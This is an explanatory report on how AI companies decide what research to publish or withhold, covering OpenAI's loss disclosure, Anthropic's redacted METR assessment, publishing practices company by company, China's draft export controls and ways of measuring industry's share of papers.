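OpenAI has recently become more open about some of its results. In October 2026 it published its models' proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. It released both with versions that a computer can check. Mathematicians can verify and build on the proofs without knowing anything about the models. The proofs give rival AI companies evidence of what OpenAI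 can do, but almost no help in doing the same.

In November OpenAI published something of more use to competitors, the record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

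Small differences in the score can evidently matter a great deal. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model would get roughly those scores if it always gave the right piece of text a 40% or a 47% chance, respectively.

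In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted from the same data that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, and inferred that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. A competitor deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on pretraining or on those later stages would want to know both findings.

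OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the published figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that shared safety measures were more urgent. He hoped companies would use the measure to compare their models and to agree on a pace for AI development. The disclosure also let OpenAI show that it was improving quickly, which may have helped it attract investors and recruits.

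Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the figures "great and rare transparency" from a closed laboratory. But the figures are far from academic publishing. OpenAI did not explain how it had improved its models, and it took the test text from its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted that the text sample was small.

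Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, chose differently that month. It had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers".

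Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw data including pretraining measurements, Anthropic's computing use by area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Some of this would show a rival where Anthropic expected the next improvements to come from. That is more sensitive than a single loss curve, so OpenAI's disclosure does not prove that Anthropic could have safely released everything. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment, but argues that Anthropic should at least publish its own loss figures.

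### Commercial reasons

The best commercial argument for secrecy is that it sustains research a company would otherwise cancel. A frontier AI company can spend billions of dollars finding and testing methods, and it has to recover that money by selling better models than its rivals do. The public still gets something from secret research, because customers can use the better models.

Secrecy also makes rivals pay to discover the same things. If four companies each spend $10 million to find a method that the first could have published, the other three spend $30 million on duplication. Outsiders can't correct an unpublished method or find uses for it in other fields. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes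 of proteins, and biologists worldwide use it. DeepMind had become more guarded before the 2025 report. It released the code for AlphaFold 2 with the paper in 2021, but it published AlphaFold 3 without code in May 2024 and, after scientists protested, released the code for academic use.

An embargo does much less damage than a permanent ban. In AI, a method can lose much of its commercial value in six months, because competitors find it themselves or move on to something better. A company that publishes after six months keeps much of its advantage, and scientists can still read, test and cite the work. But the delay hurts a young researcher who needs publications to get the next job, or whose rivals publish the same idea first.

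The commercial argument for withholding research is weakest when a paper would embarrass the company without giving away a method. ITdaily reports that Google DeepMind blocked comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Publishing them would not have revealed how Gemini worked. Customers lost most from the decision, because the comparisons would have helped them choose the model that suited them better.

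### Safety reasons

Companies withheld AI research for safety before it was worth much money. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but did not release the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and in November, having found no strong evidence of any, it released the full model. Critics thought the original fear exaggerated, and by later standards GPT-2 was plainly harmless. Still, OpenAI's caution delayed the full release by nine months, whereas it could not have recalled a dangerous model once people had copies.

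Safety is the strongest argument for withholding research, since publication can't be undone. The argument applies most clearly to instructions that would help someone cause serious harm, but companies now extend it to methods that only make AI better. If progress is already too fast for people to control safely, any efficient new training method makes the problem worse, whoever uses it. Anthropic's position fits this argument, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow down.

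But nearly everything that could accelerate other developers is also commercially valuable, so the company profits from secrecy whether or not it sincerely worries about safety. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

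The main safety argument against secrecy is that governments and outside scientists need evidence to decide whether a company's models are dangerous, and the company is a poor judge of how much evidence against it they should see. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low,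 but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Although the public statement was not false, it left out uncertainty that mattered for safety and would have taught competitors very little about how to build a model.

A company's treatment of unwelcome findings is therefore better evidence of its motives than its stated reasons are. A company that cared only about safety would hide dangerous methods but publish evidence that its own models were unsafe. A DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers, and said it published them after giving the other company time to fix the fault. If the scientist was right, the decision protected Google's relations with a competitor and did not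 help ChatGPT's users.

Outside evaluators can see some of what companies won't publish. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Companies can redact less than this. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Readers of the November assessment have to rely much more on METR's judgement. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Legislators could then read the evidence, and if they kept it confidential, Anthropic's competitors wouldn't see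 it.

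## Which companies still publish as universities do?

No large company publishes all of its AI research as a university department would. Google Research and IBM come closest, and NVIDIA releases unusually complete material with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic decide case by case what to publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese companies publish a lot of good science but leave out important facts about their best models.

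### Five tests

A company that practises academic-style publishing should pass five tests:

1. Its researchers choose many of their own problems.
2. They publish by default, so a manager needs a reason to stop a paper rather than a reason to allow one.
3. Outside referees review the work for a conference or journal.
4. Code, data or open weights come with the paper, so that others can check it and build on it.
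5. Students and visiting scientists take part.

Anyone can check the last three by reading a company's papers. The first two are much harder to check, because outsiders never see the papers a company blocked or the projects it turned down. Company statements and employee accounts help a little, though both may be one-sided.

### Google's two laboratories

Google Research calls "sharing our research and tools" core to its approach, and its website lists nearly 12,000 publications. Google Research's *Catalyzing scientific impact through global partnerships and open resources* adds that the laboratory wants research across many time scales and levels of risk. Neither statement shows how often managers refuse to let researchers publish.

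Google's papers are better evidence. Cloud companies rent out protected virtual machines, which are supposed to hide a customer's data even from the cloud company. TDXRay, which Google Research lists for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, studies what the cloud company could still learn when these machines use Intel's protection technology, for instance from the pattern in which a program uses memory. Google's researchers wrote the paper with academics, and Google itself rents out machines that use this technology. A company that published only flattering results would probably have left this paper out. Google Research also lists a 2026 paper on AnyGaze, a model that works out where a person in a picture is looking. The researchers promise to release the model and a benchmark from their 120,000 labelled images.

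Much of the work is closely tied to products. In its review of 2025, Google Research says its scientists helped Gemma, Google's open-weight model, cover more than 140 languages. The review also ranks 15 models by factual accuracy, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, though readers can't know whether Google would have published the table if Gemini had ranked lower.

Google DeepMind publishes more openly about biology than about generative AI. Its AlphaGenome model reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect nearby genes, including how strongly a cell uses them. The team released a preprint in June 2025, published the work in *Nature* in January 2026, and made the code and weights available for non-commercial research. But the company's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named thousands of contributors without giving the model's size. DeepMind's six-month embargo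 on "strategic" papers applied to generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), so its biologists may have noticed little change, while researchers working on Gemini could no longer count on publishing.

### Meta

When Meta divided its AI organisation into four teams in August 2025, it kept its older research laboratory, FAIR, as one of them. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reports that another team has the job of building Meta's large language models. But Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information that Meta was pushing FAIR to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research outside the company. FAIR's papers also face extra review, so it's no longer clear that the laboratory publishes by default.

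FAIR's work from earlier that year would pass most of the tests. V-JEPA 2, a June 2025 preprint, describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting a summary of the hidden parts of each clip. After training on another 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up and move objects. Researchers at Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, took part in the work, and Meta released the code and weights.

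Meta has become less open with its best language models. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark, the group's first model, in April 2026 but kept its design and code private. Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By August, Fortune (2026) was describing Meta's commitment to open weights as blurred because the company now mixed open and closed releases.

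### IBM, NVIDIA, Apple and Amazon

IBM passes the three visible tests comfortably. Its scientists built TerraMind with the European Space Agency and several research institutes. The model combines radar images, ordinary satellite photographs, height maps and other data about the Earth's surface, and if one kind of data is missing, it can generate a substitute from the others. The team presented it in 2025 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. Anyone can download the weights and use them, even commercially. IBM also has a long-running joint laboratory with MIT.

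NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so it gains when others train and run more models. Its August 2025 report on Nemotron Nano 2, a fairly small language model, explains how the company trained a model on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and then shrank it. NVIDIA released the weights and most of the training data, which companies share much less often. The report was not peer reviewed before release, but NVIDIA's researchers regularly publish at conferences on graphics, vision and machine learning, often with students.

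Apple published very little AI research until late 2016, when it told scientists that its researchers would be able to publish. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper whose first author was an intern, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models did well on easy versions and failed completely beyond a certain size. Critics soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could give. They could find these faults because Apple had described its tests in detail. The paper mostly examined other companies' models, so publishing it did Apple little commercial harm.

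Many of Amazon's scientists work in business teams, which makes their freedom to choose problems especially hard to judge from outside. Chronos-2, an October 2025 preprint, presents a model that forecasts quantities such as sales or electricity demand, taking into account how one series affects another. Amazon released the code and weights, and an academic journal had published the paper on the first version of Chronos. Professors can also work for the company part-time through its Amazon Scholars programme. But like DeepMind, Amazon shares specialised models more readily than its main ones, and its report on its Nova language models leaves out their sizes.

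### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic still publish serious research, but what they publish depends heavily on the subject. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three OpenAI researchers and a Georgia Tech professor argued that models learn to guess because common tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score better. Every AI company can use this argument, and it reveals almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

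Anthropic often publishes long papers on its own website, without journal review. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered questions. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas, and replacing it with one of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Outsiders can't repeat this on Claude because they don't have its weights. Anthropic partly made up for that two months later, when members of its fellowship programme for outside researchers helped release a tool that applies the method to open-weight models.

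### DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, went further than its American competitors by submitting its paper on the R1 reasoning model to *Nature*. It had released R1 and a preprint in January 2025, and the journal published the revised paper that September. Referees asked for more detail about the training data and whether R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages in its data contained text written by other AI models. It also disclosed that the reasoning stage had cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model R1 was built on. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

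DeepSeek works with students too. An intern from Peking University was first author on its paper about processing long texts with less computation, which won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The company continued to release weights after that, including the full weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use (荣, 2026, in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

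Alibaba's Qwen team won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025 for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The team trained more than 30 variants of the transformer, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and found that one small change consistently improved results. The change was to multiply each output of the attention step by a number between 0 and 1, so the model could filter out irrelevant information. Universities in China, Britain and the United States contributed, but few could have paid for all those training runs. The prize committee praised the team for sharing such results when other companies were sharing less. Even so, Alibaba offered its largest model that autumn, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. It has since released an open version of the later Qwen3.8-Max.

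ByteDance, which owns TikTok, publishes a lot of research but doesn't release the best models used in its Doubao chatbot. In 2025 its researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua University released DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, with code and data, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. ByteDance also released the weights of Seed-OSS, a medium-sized model. That year it reportedly set up a programme for long-term research whose members could pursue riskier questions, but outsiders don't know how much freedom those members have.

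### How the companies compare

In the table, "claimed" means a company says it passes a test but outsiders can't check it. "Partly" means it passes for some of its work. Microsoft's ratings are based on the practices described earlier.

| Company | Own problems | Publishes by default | Peer review | Code, data or weights | Students and visitors | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research | Claimed | Claimed | Yes | Partly | Yes | TDXRay, 2026 |
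| Google DeepMind | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | AlphaGenome, 2026 |
| Meta | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes | V-JEPA 2, 2025 |
| Microsoft Research | Partly | Claimed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Paper on web agents' errors, 2026 |
| IBM | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | TerraMind, 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nemotron Nano 2, 2025 |
| Apple | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Yes | *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025 |
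| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes | Chronos-2, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes | R1 paper, 2025 |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes | *Gated Attention*, 2025 |
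| ByteDance | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes | DAPO, 2025 |

Nearly every company takes students, including those that publish selectively. Students are cheap to employ and often become staff, so a company has good reason to take them whatever its policy on openness. Publishing by default is a much better test for telling the companies apart, but it is also the test with the least evidence available.

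### What open weights leave out

People often call a company open because it releases its models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then adapt the model to a new task and study its internal workings, without asking the company or sending it data. But the weights alone don't reveal the training text, the method or the failed experiments.

A paper can supply exactly these things. For R1, DeepSeek used a method that had the model answer the same question several times and then compared the answers:

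advantage of an answer = (its score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right one and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. The method saves a lot of computing power because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should have been. DeepSeek also reported two approaches that had not worked, including one that graded each step of the reasoning separately. A rival could not have learned the formula or the failed approaches from R1's weights.

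DeepSeek's paper still wasn't enough to reproduce its results. When the DAPO team applied the basic method to one of Alibaba's open-weight models, the model scored 30% on a difficult American mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The team concluded that DeepSeek had left out important details, and worked out its own improvements. Under the formula, if all four answers to a question are right, or all four are wrong, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The team therefore dropped such questions and sampled others until every question in a batch had both right and wrong answers. With this and several other changes, the score rose to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

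Researchers at ByteDance took a method from one competitor and applied it to a model from another, then improved the result and published it for both to use. They needed the first company's paper to learn the method and the second company's model weights to test it.

Companies can also publish methods and model weights separately. Google's transformer paper described a method, whereas in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models but said little about their training data. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on how much they disclosed about their main models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while the average was 41. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the best-known publishers of open weights, all scored below average. The index covers many things besides scientific methods, such as how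 people use a model, so it's only a rough guide to academic openness.

### Why openness has suited Chinese companies

In 2024 the leading Chinese models were behind the American ones and few people abroad used them, so their makers had few foreign sales to lose by giving the weights away. Foreign businesses that would not send confidential documents to a Chinese company could run the models on their own computers. Since R1 came out, lower prices and better performance have helped Chinese models gain ground abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

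A shortage of chips is probably another reason Chinese companies release free models. American export controls limit how many advanced chips these companies can buy, and serving millions of users takes a great many. Customers who run a model themselves supply their own chips. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when people adapt its free models on its machines.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives only temporary protection when technology changes quickly, that the company's lasting advantage is its people, and that publishing wins their respect. American laboratories used much the same recruiting argument in the 2010s. It may weaken in the same way if Chinese companies come to earn much more from their best models.

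ByteDance, which already has a popular chatbot, is the least open of the three with its best models. That fits the idea that companies share less when they have more to lose. It doesn't fit Zuckerberg's old argument well, because ByteDance, like Meta, makes most of its money from advertising and still keeps its best models closed.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of those that companies need permission to export or cannot export at all. Twenty-three concern AI, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* says they include the core technology of large language models. The public could comment until 15 November.

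The draft rules would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, the commerce ministry said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A company open-sourcing a restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence, so it could in effect release the work as soon as it had filed the forms. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

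A large model would need permission if it met any of the three conditions 荣 lists: training that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The first limit is quite high. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each piece of text, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion pieces would need 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit. The limits on size and ranking will therefore probably cover some models that the first does not.

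| Model | Condition met | Position under the draft, according to 荣 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten; 1.6 trillion parameters is below the size limit | Exempt, because its full weights are public |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Not exempt, because it is closed |

The draft rules mainly concern private transfers, so they give companies a small incentive to open their models. Baidu would need permission to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's machines, whereas anyone abroad can already download DeepSeek's model. 荣 traces the rules partly to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. China blocked the sale in April 2026.

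Open weights and papers may not get equal treatment, however. The exemption covers technology that has been made public, so a company that has released a model's weights could presumably still need permission to sell its training data and unpublished training code to a foreign partner. In its answers, the ministry also promises automatic licences for open-sourcing and for joint research that uses foreign resources, but it doesn't mention new academic papers about restricted methods. Companies have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, and a cautious legal department might hold such a paper back. Banned technologies, which include models that use what the state classes as "core data", are riskier still, because an automatic licence would presumably not apply to them.

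Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, completed registration within a week and gained the right to open-source and license their work abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). DeepSeek's existing open models would be exempt, so its registration probably concerned newer work.

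The draft is milder than what officials considered earlier. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Registration still gives the government advance notice of major releases. The government cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, but it could stop granting licences automatically before the next model comes out.

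## How much do companies add to the published record?

In 2020, 38% of the papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from a company. That share has fallen since, although the number of company papers may well have risen. Companies make more than 90% of the most notable AI models, usually without releasing the training code.

### Company papers at the leading conferences

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known count in *Science* in 2023. They looked at papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted a paper as industry's if at least one author worked for a company. By this definition, industry's share rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which repeats these figures, attributes the rise to companies' advantages in data, computing power and staff. Companies hired nearly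 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped noticeably.

Two studies using other methods found similar timing. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) took authors' affiliations directly from 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI conference papers, because the usual databases miss many affiliations. The share of papers written jointly by companies and universities grew from 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then declined until the data end in 2023. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from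 ten conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to affect the papers at that year's conferences. The secrecy that followed can't have started the fall, though it may have prolonged it. The field's growth is a more likely cause. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies would have needed about ten times as many papers to keep the same share.

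### When the count rises and the share falls

Suppose a company has 100 of the 2,000 papers at a conference, and some years later it has 150 of 6,000. Its count has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. It would have needed 300 papers to keep its original share. The company's claim that it publishes more than ever and a critic's claim that its share has halved are both true, but neither shows whether the company is withholding research.

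The number of researchers matters too. If the company had 200 at first and 400 later, its output fell from 0.5 papers per researcher to 0.375. The drop could mean more secrecy, more product work, or just that each paper now takes more people.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they cite shows a percentage, which could have fallen even as the number rose. The number is a better measure of how much companies add to the literature, though the percentage is more useful for judging their influence on the field.

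### What makes a paper a company's?

Companies' share of published papers can vary tenfold depending on whether papers with outside co-authors count. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of language processing papers had at least one company author, but only 2.68% had company authors alone. About nine in ten of the company papers had a co-author from outside industry. Likewise, the 38% figure for 2020 doesn't mean that companies wrote 38% of the papers by themselves.

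One solution is to divide the credit:

company's credit for a paper = number of its authors ÷ number of all authors

If the company in the example wrote its first 100 papers alone, it gets 100 credits. If its staff make up two-fifths of the authors on each of the later 150, it gets 60. Its paper count rises by 50%, while its credit falls by 40%. But dividing the credit can also be unfair, since a single company author may have had the main idea or provided all the computing power.

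Internships also make companies' contributions harder to count. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a company may list the company, the university or both on the paper. If the student lists only the university, the count leaves out the company, even though it paid for the work. A paper that lists the company counts as industry's, even if the student did half the work at the university. Professors with part-time company jobs cause the same problem.

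A company could also stop its scientists from publishing their best methods and still appear on dozens of papers coauthored with students. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics led most joint papers, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that the company papers that remain may be essentially academic research.

Counting by funding can miss company research, because scientists employed by a company may not acknowledge it as the source of their salaries. Gnewuch and Ruas therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. This helps to explain why they found 11% for 2020, while Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found 38%.

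The choice of conferences matters most when comparing individual companies. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023, Alibaba had 544, Microsoft's other researchers had 407, Meta had 98, and Google had 57. Google's researchers publish heavily at NeurIPS and other conferences that the study didn't cover, so its low count doesn't mean that it hardly works with universities.

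### Highly cited papers and notable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a much broader database, with about 258,000 AI publications from 2024. Companies produced 11.5% of them. The database includes many journals and less selective conferences, where companies presumably publish less. The figure also leaves out papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown. There could be many of these, since the database had no country for 39% of the year's publications.

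Papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as other papers, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Some of this advantage may come from a famous company's name or from software released with the paper, rather than from better science.

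Industry also produces fewer of the most-cited papers, however. Stanford HAI credits it with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and six from 2024. Most of this fall came after ChatGPT, unlike the drop in conference share, so it fits the secrecy explanation better. But the index counts joint papers separately. Google alone was on seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, so at least one of them must not be among the six credited to industry. Companies may therefore have published fewer of the most-cited papers and also written more of them with universities.

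By contrast, most notable models come from companies. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited. Of the 95 it listed for 2025, companies made 87 alone and five with universities, while universities made one alone. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Microsoft had the fourth-highest total since 2014, with 42, but is not among the 20 organisations in the index's ranking for 2025.

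| Measure | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten conferences with a company author | 38% in 2020 | Brookings |
| Papers at ten conferences that acknowledge company funding | 9% in 2022 | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| Language-processing papers with a company author | 28%, 2000–2024 | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
| Language-processing papers with company authors only | 3%, 2000–2024 | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
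| All AI publications in a broad database | 11.5% in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, excluding joint ones | 6% in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, excluding joint ones | 92% in 2025 | Stanford HAI |

A company can get a model onto Epoch's list without publishing how the model was made. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code. The list is therefore a poor measure of who adds to the scientific literature, though it works well for identifying who can build important models.

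Ordinary conference papers, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Since 2018, company papers have tended to document their experiments more fully than academic ones, although the difference over the whole decade could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. If so, they have less reason to withhold details.

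### Preprints and reports that skip review

Conference counts miss anything a company releases only as a preprint or on its own website. They leave out OpenAI's secretive GPT-4 report, but also Anthropic's study of Claude's internal steps, which many scientists would consider a serious contribution. Gnewuch and Ruas warn that the fall in company-funded papers since 2020 may partly reflect companies moving to preprints and their own channels rather than publishing less.

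Including preprints would solve this problem but create others. A report that doesn't disclose its method would count as much as the Transformer paper, and one piece of work could count twice if the preprint and the conference version had different titles. There are enough preprints for this to matter. The database behind the Stanford HAI figures had about 62,500 AI publications from 2024 in preprint repositories and about 62,000 from conferences. Some of those preprints will later appear at a conference and others will never go through review, but anyone counting the latest year's publications can't yet tell which are which.

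### How the Transparency Index awards points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what companies disclose rather than how many papers they write. It scored 13 companies on their main models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover how the company built the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. Companies could then respond to their initial scores, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

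The final average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

These falls probably exaggerate the change in what companies disclose, because only nine indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve. A company that published the same information in both years could lose points.

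Companies also co-operated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies had used their 2024 reports to release information for the first time, so a company that stopped reporting could score lower without withdrawing anything. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apple declined to take part and received no score, so the average excludes them.

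Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025. It still had one of the three highest transparency scores.

Only three of the 100 indicators are specifically about training methods and code, and a company can earn many more points for explaining its rules for users. Companies did worst on the indicators most useful to other scientists. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for how they built the model, compared with 17.8 of the 36 for its use. Google, OpenAI and Amazon earned none of the four points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

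A company with a low score may still have contributed a lot. DeepSeek scored 32 for R1, even though other companies learned a valuable training method from its paper on the model. The index gives one point each for explaining a training objective and for stating which languages the training data contained, but the explanation could be far more useful to another scientist.

### The importance of what companies withhold

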